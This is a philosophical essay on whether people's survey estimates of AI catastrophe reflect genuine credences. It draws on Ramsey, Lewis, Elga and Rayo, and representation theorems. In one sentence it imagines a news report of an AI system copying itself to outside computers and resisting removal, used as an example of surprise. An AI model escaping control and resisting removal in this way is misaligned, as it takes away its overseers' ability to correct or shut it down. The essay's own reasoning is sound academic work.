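A person can believe, in Harman's all-or-nothing way, that the chance of AI catastrophe is 5%. Their credence is then on record, but the number is part of what they believe, like the number in "the bridge is 300 metres long", rather than attached to the belief itself.

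Some philosophers hold that every credence is a belief of this kind. Moon and Jackson (2020) defend the view in *Credence*, although only one of them accepts it. On their version, being 60% confident that it will rain is the same as believing that rain is 60% likely. The belief can also be vague. Someone who believes that rain is likely has a high credence with no exact value, and someone who believes only that it might rain has a credence somewhere above zero. One point in the view's favour is that it sounds contradictory to say "Fred is confident that it will rain, but he doesn't believe it is likely".

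This makes the explicit standard much easier to meet. A person who has long believed that AI is "very unlikely" to wipe out humanity has an explicit credence, though not a numerical one.

Critics object that the view requires too much of ordinary thinkers. The philosopher David Christensen imagines someone who is 40% confident that a student called Jocko cheated on a test. If their belief were about frequencies, they would need to have in mind a group of cases, 40% of which involved cheating, which seems far-fetched. If it were about their own confidence, the account would be circular. Frankish adds that people describe children and animals, who have no concept of probability, as more or less confident of things.

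Moon and Jackson answer that they mean "probable" in an everyday sense, roughly how well a person's information supports a claim. Before doing the multiplication, Fred may think it very unlikely that 567 × 123 = 69,741. After doing it, he thinks it very likely. The equation was true throughout, so Fred's first thought can't have been about how often it is true. Young children seem able to think this way, for instance that Sally is probably at the mall, might be at home and couldn't be at the North Pole. Even a dog may think its owner might give it a bone. As for Jocko, hardly anyone would be exactly 40% confident unless they had been given a statistic, and then they would have a belief about a probability after all.

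The defence works well for words like "probably" and "might", but less well for the figures in surveys of AI risk. A child can know that Sally is probably at the mall without having any idea whether to say 70% or 90%.

A harder objection grants that people have beliefs about how well the evidence supports a claim, and argues that these can differ from their credences. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses the case of Amy, who knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain enormous prime number, 2^82,589,933 − 1, ends in 1 or 3. Amy also knows that it must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Her information settles the matter, because anyone could in principle do the multiplication, so she believes that it supports delivery either completely or not at all. She hasn't done the multiplication, however, and seems to be 50% confident that the package is there.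 (The number ends in 1, so it is.)

Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50%, meaning that she relies on it for a particular purpose without believing it. People often do this. A diner who keeps getting either $45 or $55 when working out a tip may settle on $50 so that everyone can pay and leave, knowing that $50 is wrong on either calculation. Lennertz leaves open whether acceptance counts as a credence, but leans towards saying that it doesn't and that Amy only acts as if she had one.

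A survey respondent could be doing the same as the diner. The form requires a number, 5% seems good enough, and the respondent relies on it until the page is finished. If acceptance isn't a credence, the respondent may not have had a credence of 5% even while typing it.

### Keeping only a few possibilities open

The philosopher Richard Holton goes further than Harman, and Moon and Jackson count him among those who doubt that credences exist at all. His argument starts from the limits of human memory and attention. Someone who has decided to catch the 8:15 train can arrange the rest of the day around it, instead of making several plans at once to keep every train open. Holton thinks people settle on a plain belief and build on it in much the same way, because they couldn't cope with a weight for every possibility.

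Experiments give this some support. People who read that an animal in a story was probably a dog remembered the "probably" but didn't use it when judging how likely the animal was to chew slippers. Their judgments were much the same as when they were told outright that it was a dog.

Holton also points to how badly people calculate with probabilities. Suppose 1% of women have a disease, a test detects 90% of cases, and 9% of healthy women also test positive. Most people can't work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to be ill. They do better when the problem is given in counts. Out of 1,000 women, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy, so the answer is 9 out of 98, or about 9%. Holton cites a survey of experienced doctors in which fewer than one in ten solved a problem of this kind from percentages, but about half solved it from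 counts. If people reasoned with credences, Holton argues, percentages should be easier, since they supply the credences the calculation requires. People seem instead to be doing arithmetic with the numbers they have read.

This is good evidence about conscious calculation, which is all Holton means it to cover. Holton accepts that unconscious processes may use probabilities, so Staffel's point about automatic thinking could also be true.

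When people can't settle on a plain belief, Holton says, they treat both outcomes as live possibilities and plan for each. They needn't have a number for either, or even a view about which is more likely. They can also give something a probability above zero without treating it as live, as most people do with a meteor destroying their city tomorrow. Someone could sincerely say in a survey that AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity and still plan their whole life as if the chance were zero.

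Insurance is a problem for this view. A driver who thinks theft is unlikely may pay $10 to insure a car but refuse to pay $1,000. Theft is a live possibility at either price, so something more fine-grained must explain the choice. Holton can say that the driver has a plain belief about the chance of theft. That may be right, but Moon and Jackson would call that belief a credence.

### A researcher and a survey respondent

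A researcher who has published a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe, and remembers it, had a number in mind before being surveyed. By the explicit standard, this person had a credence, provided they still believed the estimate. This condition is needed because people also remember estimates they have abandoned, as Carlsmith presumably remembered his earlier estimate after raising it.

The record also covers only the claim the researcher worked on. If Carlsmith had answered a survey question about human extinction by 2100, he would have had to derive a new number from his old one by adjusting for the later date and the different outcome.

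A respondent who has never considered AI catastrophe has no such record, so by the explicit standard they had no credence and made up their answer. They didn't hold it implicitly in Harman's sense either, because they couldn't easily have inferred it from what they already believed. Everyone who works out 104 + 3 gets 107, however the question is put, but the public's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI changed enormously with the question's format. The respondent may still have implicitly believed something less precise, such as that there will be people around next year.

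The explicit standard leads to the same conclusion about someone who has followed the debate for years but never put the risk into words or figures, even if one estimate immediately sounds too high to them and another too low.

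## Look for a disposition

Many philosophers think a person can have a credence in AI catastrophe without ever having put the risk into words or numbers. The credence doesn't have to be recorded in the mind, because it can consist in how the person would act, compare risks and draw conclusions. This kind of credence is called a *dispositional credence*.

A disposition is a tendency that shows only in certain conditions. Salt in a dry packet still has the tendency to dissolve in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous even when he isn't thinking about them, which is most of the time. Treating credences as dispositions also avoids Harman's argument that nobody could store enough numbers, since a disposition doesn't need its own number in memory.

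### Ramsey on degrees of belief

The view goes back to *Truth and Probability*, a 1926 essay by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey suggested that the degree of a belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, such as that the floor will hold. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), an exchange with Staffel, Clarke follows Ramsey and warns that philosophers still often confuse credence with felt confidence.

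People can still have some idea of how strongly they believe something. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom quotes Ramsey's explanation that they are often judging how they would act in imaginary situations. A person who answers a survey about AI may therefore be predicting their own behaviour, and such predictions can be badly wrong. Rowbottom points out that people often imagine they would step in to stop a violent crime in public, although studies of bystanders suggest that very few do. So even when someone has a credence, the number they report may not match it.

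Research on memory gives another reason not to insist on a record. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, describes evidence that people remember the gist of what they learn and rebuild the rest when they need it, partly from cues in the question. If a belief required a stored copy of its content, Frise argues, people would have hardly any beliefs apart from the ones they were using at the time. A few well-memorised facts might be exceptions. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the dispositional account and argue that people store beliefs in a variety of formats. But nobody can observe stored beliefs directly, so even on their view we have to infer what someone believes from what they do, say and feel.

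### Being ready to form a credence

The dispositional account could easily attribute credences to people who don't have them. If being ready to give *some* number in a survey were enough, everyone would already have a credence in every claim they could be asked about.

In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a *dispositional belief*, which a person already has but isn't thinking about, from a *disposition to believe*, which is only a readiness to form a belief when something prompts it.

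Most people have never counted the windows in their home. If someone asks, they can walk through the rooms in their mind and count, say, fourteen. Before counting, they were ready to believe there were fourteen, but they didn't believe it yet. A neighbour who also has fourteen windows, and counted them last year when ordering blinds, has believed it ever since, even while asleep. The two differ in how they respond when nobody asks them for the number. If a shop advertises a pack of twelve blinds, the neighbour sees straight away that it is too small, while the other person has to stop and count.

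Two of Audi's terms make the distinction more exact. *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition* (Byerly, 2012) explains them with the example of a fragile glass. The *realization conditions* of the glass's fragility involve a certain amount of pressure, and its *constitutive manifestations* involve breaking. When a person is merely disposed to form a credence in AI catastrophe, the realization condition is the survey question and the manifestation is a new credence. When the person already has the credence, its manifestations are effects such as wariness or less surprise at a piece of news. Being disposed to form a credence doesn't mean already having one, just as sand isn't fragile merely because someone could melt it and make a fragile glass.

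The line between the two isn't sharp. Harman's implicit beliefs are those a person could easily infer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that how quickly someone can work something out is a matter of degree. A person can tell at once whether a giraffe would fit in their kitchen, but might need perhaps ten seconds to work out how many windows their home has.

Speed can't be the whole test, though, because a respondent can also type "5%" in two seconds. The source of the answer also matters. People know enough about their home to work out how many windows it has, so they should get fourteen whether they count room by room or sketch the outside of the house. The public's answers about AI extinction depended heavily on the format of the Forecasting Research Institute's question. This suggests that many respondents were further from having a credence than someone who has never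 counted their windows is from having a belief about the number.

### What a credence explains when nobody asks

People show their beliefs in many ways. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) takes an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will tell others so, agree with those who say the same, and skate warily, if at all. A credence in AI catastrophe should likewise explain several things about a person who has never seen a survey on the subject.

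A credence in AI catastrophe might help explain a person's choice of career. A graduate may turn down a job at an AI company, or take a pay cut to work on safety. But a career also depends on money, talent and how much the person cares about future generations, so someone with a credence of 1% may change jobs while someone with a credence of 20% does not. Votes are hard to interpret for the same reason. A voter may think the danger is serious and still choose a candidate because of tax policy.

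The two survey answers should still lead to very different politics. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, more than the two world wars caused together. A chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270, roughly the number of people on a large airliner. A voter with the higher credence would have good reason to ask every candidate about AI, while one with the lower could reasonably ignore the risk. Most people do ignore it, but this doesn't show that they hold the lower credence, since they may think they can do nothing about it or may never have considered it.

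People can worry about an outcome they have no power over, but worry is still a poor guide to the size of a credence. Someone who has just seen a frightening film may lie awake over a danger they think very unlikely, because it is on their mind. Ramsey's point applies here too, since a researcher who has taken a high risk for granted for years may feel quite calm about it.

Surprise is more useful, because people can't easily choose what surprises them. Suppose the news reports that an AI system has copied itself to outside computers and resisted attempts to remove it. Someone who had thought such systems might well escape human control will be alarmed but not astonished, while someone who had thought the idea was science fiction should be astonished. Surprise at other people's opinions can also be informative, such as a reader's surprise at an estimate of 50%.

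People also compare risks without being asked, for instance by telling a friend that they'd worry about a pandemic first. They also hedge, and Clarke points out that people with a lower credence tend to hedge more, from "the cat is on the mat" through "probably" to "I'm not sure, but maybe". A parent who often says "if we're all still here" when talking about their children's retirement may be revealing a credence, unless it's just a figure of speech.

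### Two answers from one person

Suppose one respondent gave both of the Institute's median answers for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, 2% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 30 million when asked for "1 in X". Each answer shows a disposition to give that answer when asked in that way, but the two answers can't both be the respondent's credence.

In a passage that Rowbottom quotes, Ramsey says that the degree of a belief, like an interval of time, has no precise meaning until we say how to measure it. Ramsey thought that for many purposes we can assume different ways of measuring it give the same result, although this is "only approximately true". The assumption is reasonable for beliefs about whether it will rain tomorrow, but it fails badly for beliefs about extinction from AI.

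In his early work, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti avoided the problem by choosing one measurement, defining a person's degree of belief as the betting rate they are disposed to accept as fair. We could similarly define the credence as the respondent's percentage answer, but that would only name one of the two answers. We still wouldn't know which of them, if either, has anything to do with how the respondent thinks and acts the rest of the time.

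A better defence of relying on one format is that the other interferes with how people express their credence. A fragile glass wrapped in a thick blanket doesn't break when it falls, but it is still fragile. In the same way, the percentage scale may hide the very low credence of people who can't write small percentages, or the list of rare events may lead people whose credence is 2% to give a lower number. Rowbottom similarly says that the difficulty of measuring a degree of belief is a weak argument that it doesn't exist, since on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, particles always have definite positions even though measuring them disturbs them.

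A question's format may hide a respondent's real credence, but a supporter of either format can say that the other one does this. To choose between them, we need evidence beyond the two answers. If the respondent's credence was really 1 in 30 million, for example, news of an escaped AI system should have shocked them even before they saw the list of rare events. Until someone collects such evidence, there is no good reason to treat either format as the one that works.

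It's also possible that the respondent thought only that extinction from AI was "very unlikely", and that both numbers express this badly. That attitude would cover a range of nearly six orders of magnitude. It would still explain a good deal, such as why the respondent finds an estimate of 50% ridiculous. But it couldn't explain any choice that depends on where in the range the risk lies, such as whether to support an expensive treaty.

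This fits the survey results fairly well, but people could be making up the answer "very unlikely" when asked. Someone might save for their grandchildren's education because they judge AI catastrophe to be very unlikely, or because it has never crossed their mind. Better evidence of an existing credence would be that they once told a worried friend the idea was far-fetched, and gave a reason.

### Information that depends on the prompt

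The respondent's mind may also not be unified enough to have one answer. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't say. Jack has the information, but he can recall it when given the name and not when given the apartment number.

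Elga and Rayo conclude that we can't describe what a person believes just by listing the information they have. We also need to say in which situations they can use it. They do this with an *access table*, which pairs each situation with the information available in it. The table for our imaginary respondent would look like this:

| Situation | Chance of AI extinction the respondent goes by |
|---|---|
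| Asked for a percentage | 2% |
| Asked for "1 in X" after reading a list of rare events | 1 in 30 million |
| Reading the news, choosing a job, voting | Unknown |

The respondent is more like the witness in another of Elga and Rayo's examples than like Jack, who never contradicts himself. After seeing a crime, the witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. The witness isn't unsure, since they show no doubt in either situation, and calling them confused isn't enough, because it leaves out what they will do in each case.

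*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) turns this into a theory of choice. It represents one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each of which assigns consistent probabilities. In a situation c, a person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to P_c, the function for c. Suppose our respondent would pay up to $1 million to prevent an extinction that was certain to happen. If they thought in percentages, they should be willing to pay up to 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 to remove the risk. If they thought in "1 in X", they should pay no more than about 3 cents.

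It seems unlikely that the respondent would really pay $20,000 in one case and 3 cents in the other, and this points to a weakness in the explanation. If we can add a new row for every way of asking, the table will fit any answers and explain none of them. Elga and Rayo discuss this danger, and want the situations to be specific enough to capture how the person behaves but broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. The witness meets that standard, because the same bearded face guides their choice in one line-up after another. The 2% row would meet it if the respondent also acted on something like 2% whenever the subject came up in percentages, for example when reading about experts' estimates. A row that predicts only the answer to one survey question just repeats that answer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds models of this kind promising, but calls the picture of information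 stored in separate fragments a crude simplification.

Even a good access table wouldn't show that the respondent had a 2% credence before the survey. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy with a bookseller who ships every order quickly. Customers may not care whether the books were already in a warehouse or were printed that morning. An access table similarly records what a person can use at once, but not whether it was there in advance. That difference matters to anyone asking whether a survey answer reports an earlier credence.

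Some philosophers would say that Jack has no belief about 23-H until he hears his neighbour's name, and then quickly acquires one. Elga and Rayo ask what in his earlier state of mind let him answer so easily. The obvious explanation is his memory of the neighbour. For a survey respondent, the explanation might be years of reading about AI, or just a habit of writing small whole numbers for unlikely things. That habit would produce much the same answer about an asteroid or a supervolcano, so it isn't a credence about AI.

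### Credences that change with the situation

Perhaps the respondent had a definite credence each time, and it changed between the two questions. Rowbottom argues that degrees of belief can shift a great deal with context, and describes two ways this could happen.

In one, new information brings a different conditional credence into play. Rowbottom writes D(p | b) for how confident a person is of p when b is their background information. A person working in their office may be confident that nobody is outside, and then hear a knock. Other shifts are less reasonable. Kaipeng, a character of Schwitzgebel's, sincerely argues that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Rowbottom suggests that Kaipeng's degree of belief that death is bad might be 0.1 when death seems far off and 0.9 when it seems close:

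D(death is bad | death is not imminent) = 0.1

D(death is bad | death is imminent) = 0.9

A person's credence can also change with their mood while their information stays the same. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Antonio, feels certain that God is at work when a child is born, and finds the idea foolish when the church gossips come round. Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk seems to be a real case, since it depends partly on his mood. Rowbottom suggests that when we say what such a person believes, we usually mean what they believe when calm.

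Schwitzgebel objects that if credences shift, we can't say what someone believes while they are mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. Rowbottom replies that credences may shift only when something triggers a change, and may otherwise stay the same through lawn-mowing, washing up and sleep. That seems right for Carlsmith, who had worked out an estimate that his moods could then push up or down. But it is hard to see what steady value a respondent who had never thought about AI extinction would hold between surveys.

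Rowbottom also connects conditional credences to Audi's distinction. D(p | b) is the degree of belief a person is *disposed to have* in p when b is their background information. Until b is part of that background, the person has only a disposition to believe p to that degree. So someone who would have a credence of 2% after reading a percentage question doesn't necessarily have it before reading the question. Even if a respondent's answer of 2% in the survey was sincere, the credence may have been new. Rowbottom claims only that shifts like these are a serious possibility, and no one has shown that they happened in the Institute's survey.

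### Credence as a basic notion

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it is a mistake to define credence in terms of bets or any other behaviour. They take credence as a basic notion, which we understand through its role in our theories of how people reason and choose. Physicists treat electric charge in a similar way, and learn about it from what charged things do. Eriksson and Hájek point out that ordinary language has plenty of ways to convey degrees of belief, such as "I'm almost certain" and "I'm fairly confident".

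Under their proposal, a credence isn't by definition a disposition to give a certain answer, so we don't have to conclude from two conflicting answers that the respondent had two credences. One or both answers may be bad evidence. The proposal also allows for someone who has a credence but no way of acting on it, such as a prisoner who hears about AI on the radio.

But we can't tell from the proposal what the respondent's credence was, or whether they had one. If we understand credence through its role, something that plays no part in what a person expects, says or chooses can hardly be called a credence. We still have to look at the same evidence as Ramsey would.

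### How many signs agree

Elga and Rayo follow Schwitzgebel in saying that a person believes something if they have enough of the dispositions that people ordinarily associate with believing it. Having access to it in just one situation is not enough, on their view. The dispositional approach also gives a practical test for credences. A person has a dispositional credence in AI catastrophe to the extent that several signs of it agree when nobody has asked for a probability, and the credence is only as precise as that agreement.

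Suppose a software engineer has never estimated the risk. The engineer thinks a colleague who says 50% is being absurd, which suggests a credence below perhaps 20%. The engineer also thinks a columnist who compares AI to asteroid strikes is complacent, which suggests a credence above 0.1%. Finally, the engineer gives money to a group that works on AI safety after considering one that works on pandemics, which might fit any credence from 1% to 50%. All three signs fit a credence between 1% and 20%, so the engineer's credence is roughly in that range. If the engineer then answers 5% in a survey, the rough size of that answer reflects an existing belief, but the engineer probably chose 5% over 3% or 10% on the spot.

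The signs should also be of different kinds. If someone repeats a podcaster's 10% estimate in three conversations, that is still one sign, and it may show only that they remember the podcast.

Many members of the public may show no signs of such a disposition. If they have never argued about AI extinction, compared it with anything or changed a plan because of it, we can learn very little from an answer of 2% about what they believed the day before. Other people show conflicting signs. Someone may warn friends that AI will probably kill everyone, yet be astonished by each new piece of evidence that it is dangerous. No single number fits both the warnings and the astonishment, and the person's survey answer will depend on which disposition the question happens to bring out.

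The engineer's range is also less certain than it looks, because we can't infer a probability from a donation without knowing what the engineer values. Someone with a small credence and great concern for future generations could make the same donation as someone with a large credence and mild concern.

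## Infer the credence from behaviour as a whole

The engineer's donation is hard to interpret on its own, but the engineer's other choices might show how much they care about future generations. With enough choices, we could try to work out the engineer's beliefs and values together. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person's credences and desires simply are the ones that make best sense of everything the person does.

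### Solving for beliefs and desires together

The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and how he would have moved in other circumstances. This interpreter knows nothing yet about Karl's mind and has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis was asking what makes it true that Karl has one set of beliefs and desires rather than another, not proposing a method for psychologists.

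Lewis lists six principles that the answer must respect, and two of them matter most for credences. The Rationalization Principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. In Lewis's terms, whatever Karl does should have at least as much *expected utility* as anything else he could have done. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by Karl's credence in each, and the utility of an outcome is a number for how much he values it. The Principle of Charity is that Karl should believe and want what is reasonable for someone who has had his experiences, including any mistakes we would have made in his place.

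Survey answers are behaviour too. In the method Lewis prefers, the interpreter first explains Karl's speech in the same way as the rest of his behaviour. If a respondent types 2% and later 1 in 30 million, one explanation is that they wanted to finish the form and nothing depended on the number.

On this view, people can have a credence in something they have never considered. Suppose a nurse has never thought about AI wiping out humanity but is paying into a pension that starts in 2055. The payments make sense only if the nurse is fairly confident that people will be around then. The nurse therefore has a fairly low credence in extinction from any cause, including AI. But a pension would still be worth buying if the chance of extinction were 10% or 20%, so the payments set only a loose upper limit on the nurse's credence.

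In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later admits that he stated the problem too individualistically. On his revised view, we identify a state of mind by what it typically does in the people who have it. So even the prisoner who hears about AI on the radio can have a high credence in catastrophe, if the same state of mind would typically lead other people to act on it.

### What a representation theorem proves

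Some mathematical results seem to show that choices alone can reveal a person's credences. A *representation theorem* states that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function according to which they always prefer the option with the higher expected utility. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott 2021) mentions a 1981 review of 28 such theorems.

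Ramsey's 1926 essay contains the first such method. It starts with something the person doesn't care about in itself and thinks as likely as not, such as a coin landing heads. If the person is indifferent between a weekend in Rome and a coin flip between Paris and Oslo, then the utility of Rome is halfway between the other two. Enough such comparisons give a scale for utility, and credences can then be inferred from choices about other gambles. If someone is indifferent between a certain outcome worth 20 on that scale and a gamble worth 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, their credence in rain is 20/100, or 0.2.

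In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem about preferences between acts, where an act is anything that leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world. Some of his conditions require consistency; for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. To get a single probability function, Savage also needed a very rich set of acts, including acts with the same consequence in every state, and had to assume that a consequence is worth the same whichever state it occurs in. Under these conditions, only one probability function fits the preferences. The utility function is also fixed, apart from its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

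Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided Savage's strange acts by letting people rank propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the train". Under their theorem, many probability functions usually fit the same preferences. A single function fits only if the person's utilities have no upper or lower limit, so that for any outcome there is a much better one and a much worse one.

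### One payment, two very different beliefs

Suppose a respondent would pay at most $60 for a measure that cuts the risk of extinction from AI by 1% of its size, whatever that size is. If p is their credence in extinction and L is the loss they think it would bring, in dollars, the measure is worth 0.01 × p × L to them. Both of the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for the public fit the payment:

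0.01 × 0.02 × $300,000 = $60

0.01 × (1 / 30,000,000) × $180 billion = $60

The payment fixes only the product of p and L, which is $6,000 in both cases. The $180 billion is the rate at which the respondent would trade money for small cuts in the risk, not a sum they have. It comes to $22.50 for each of the world's 8 billion people, which is not an absurd amount of concern for strangers.

More offers of the same kind don't help, because on either interpretation the respondent would pay $600 for a measure that cut the risk by 10% of its size. An offer to cut the risk by a fixed amount could distinguish the two, but only if the respondent believes the measure would lower the risk by that much. If they would pay $60 to lower it by 1 in 10,000, then L is $600,000 and p is 1%. But someone whose credence is 1 in 30 million can't believe the measure would do this, because they don't think there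 is that much risk to remove.

### Prizes that nobody could spend

Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world is reasonable for a $100 bet on tomorrow's weather but fails for a $100 bet on human extinction. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if AI wipes out humanity by 2100, and another pays $100 if six coins in a row land heads, which has a chance of about 1.6%. Almost everyone would choose the coins. On Savage's assumption, this means they think extinction is less likely than six heads. But someone who thought extinction was 50% likely would also choose the coins, because the extinction ticket would pay out only if they were dead and couldn't spend the money.

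Bettors can partly get around this by paying in advance. A sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays it with interest in a year if humanity still exists. Suppose the worried person would normally agree to repay up to $103. If they think there is a 2% chance of extinction within the year, they should be willing to promise up to 103 / 0.98, or about $105.10. But someone who is more impatient for cash might promise the same amount. A credence of 1 in 30 million would add far less than a cent, which no one could detect.

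Savage also assumes a rich set of acts, which is a problem because the set includes acts that lead to a quiet retirement in every state, even those where humanity is extinct. Elliott points out that this assumption is more plausible if we describe consequences so roughly that a person cares about only two or three different ones. Even then, no act could make humanity survive in a state where it has died out.

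The $60 problem returns if we drop the assumption that prizes keep their value. Halving a state's probability relative to the others and doubling the value of everything that happens in it leaves the person's choices the same.

### Changing the numbers without changing the choices

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't need Savage's assumption, but it allows probability and value to trade off in another way. Let P(X) be the person's credence in X and V(X) the value they give it, on a scale where their overall prospects are worth 0. The following numbers fit their preferences equally well:

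P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + cV(X))

Here c can be any number that keeps 1 + cV(X) above zero for every X. For simplicity, suppose that humanity either survives or is wiped out by AI, and that all futures with the same outcome are equally good or bad. A person with a 2% credence in extinction could give survival a value of 1 and extinction a value of −49, so that the expected value is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−49) = 0.

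| c | Credence in extinction | Value of extinction | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 51% | −1.92 | 2 |
| 0 | 2% | −49 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.02% | −96.1 | 0.99 |
| about 0.0204 | 1 in 30 million | −29.4 million | 0.98 |

All of these rows describe a person with the same preferences. The philosopher James Joyce therefore proposes to start from people's comparisons of likelihood as well as their preferences. For example, if a person thinks extinction is less likely than a coin landing heads, that rules out the 51% row.

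Zynda raises a different problem in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Even if probabilities fit a person's preferences, that alone doesn't show that their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Zynda replaces the usual probability p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 for certainly false to 10 for certainly true. A credence of 2% becomes 1.18. These numbers break the laws of probability, since heads and tails get 5.5 each, which adds up to 11 instead of 10. But they still fit the person's choices if we also change the decision rule to weight each utility by b − 1. This multiplies every option's expected utility by nine, so the ranking of options stays the same.

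*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* asks whether numbers like Zynda's describe a different psychology or are just another notation. For estimates of AI risk, they look like another notation, because anyone can convert 1.18 back to 2%, much like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. The conversion does change ratios, since 4% is twice 2% but 1.36 isn't twice 1.18. Jeffrey and Bolker's transformation is more serious because it turns a small risk into a better-than-even chance on the same scale.

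### People who break the conditions

All of this assumes that people's preferences meet the theorems' conditions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that they don't. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although they save $10 either way. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they turned down.

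Feelings can also make people act in ways that don't reflect their beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many people know cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room rather than brush one off their desk. Similarly, someone might sign a petition against advanced AI out of dread while thinking the danger very small.

A defender could say that people meet the conditions approximately. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories predict people's choices better than expected utility theory does. One is cumulative prospect theory, on which people typically give small probabilities more weight than they would if they maximised expected utility. If someone treats a 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe as seriously as a maximiser would treat a 1% risk, an interpreter who assumes that they maximise expected utility will wrongly conclude that their credence is 1%.

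Even if a person met every condition, their real credences might differ from the ones in the theorem. In one of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet he keeps protecting her. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* answer that when someone's preferences meet the conditions, the best explanation is usually that the person really has the beliefs and desires the theorem assigns. That is reasonable for someone who meets the conditions, but it doesn't help with the many people who don't.

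In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott (2017) proves a theorem with much weaker requirements. It allows for people who miss logical consequences, have credences that break the laws of probability, and maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. This answers part of the objection, since a person can be inconsistent about groceries and still have measurable credences. But to measure someone's credence in AI extinction, we would still need to know how they rank gambles that depend on whether it happens, and few people have faced such a gamble.

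### Breaking ties between interpretations

Lewis never expected choices to settle a person's beliefs by themselves. Elliott illustrates the problem with three possible worlds that are exactly alike in everything Karl ever sees or does. We can imagine that they differ only in what happens after his death, and that humanity dies out in the first. Two interpretations then fit his life equally well:

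| World | Credence A | Value A | Credence B | Value B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (humanity dies out) | 10% | 3 | 30% | 7 |
| 2 | 20% | 6 | 30% | 7 |
| 3 | 30% | 9 | 0% | 5 |

On both interpretations, the three worlds have a total probability of 60% and an average value of 7. Other worlds make up the remaining 40%. Nothing Karl does or learns can separate the three, so his choices would be the same either way.

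Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops a stranger case from a sketch by Lewis. Karl hits one end of a seesaw so that the banknotes on the other end fly up within reach. He may want to be rich and believe that the world is normal, or he may believe that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him and want to be rich in a world like that. Both interpretations explain why he hits the seesaw, and Williams shows that, on one standard theory of choice, an interpretation of the second kind can explain everything Karl does.

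Lewis's solution was to favour some interpretations over others. Charity counts against the second account of the seesaw, because nothing in Karl's life has given him a reason to believe anything so odd. Lewis also thought that some contents are more natural than others, so a belief about human beings is a better candidate than one about human beings within 300 miles.

These tie-breakers are good at ruling out bizarre beliefs but much less useful for choosing between credences of 2% and 0.01%, because reasonable people hold both. Charity requires the interpreter to decide what someone with Karl's evidence ought to believe about AI, which is what experts and superforecasters disagree about. Lewis accepts that interpreters must rely on their own judgement, asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But then an interpreter who thinks catastrophe likely will tend to attribute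 a higher credence to the nurse than a sceptic would.

### An ordering and wide limits

Behaviour is more informative about how two risks compare. Suppose the respondent who would pay $60 to cut the risk of extinction from AI by 1% of its size would pay $180 to do the same for extinction from a pandemic. If the respondent thinks both extinctions would be equally bad, the size of the loss, L, cancels out, and they think extinction from a pandemic is three times as likely. The comparison would mislead us if the respondent thought extinction from AI was less bad because intelligent machines would live on.

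Other choices can set limits on the credence. Suppose the respondent would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, which puts the value of their life at $10 million. If extinction from AI would come within their lifetime, L is at least $10 million, so p is at most $6,000 / $10 million, or 0.06%. If they also value the life of each of the 8 billion other people at $20, L is at least about $160 billion and p is at most about 1 in 27 million.

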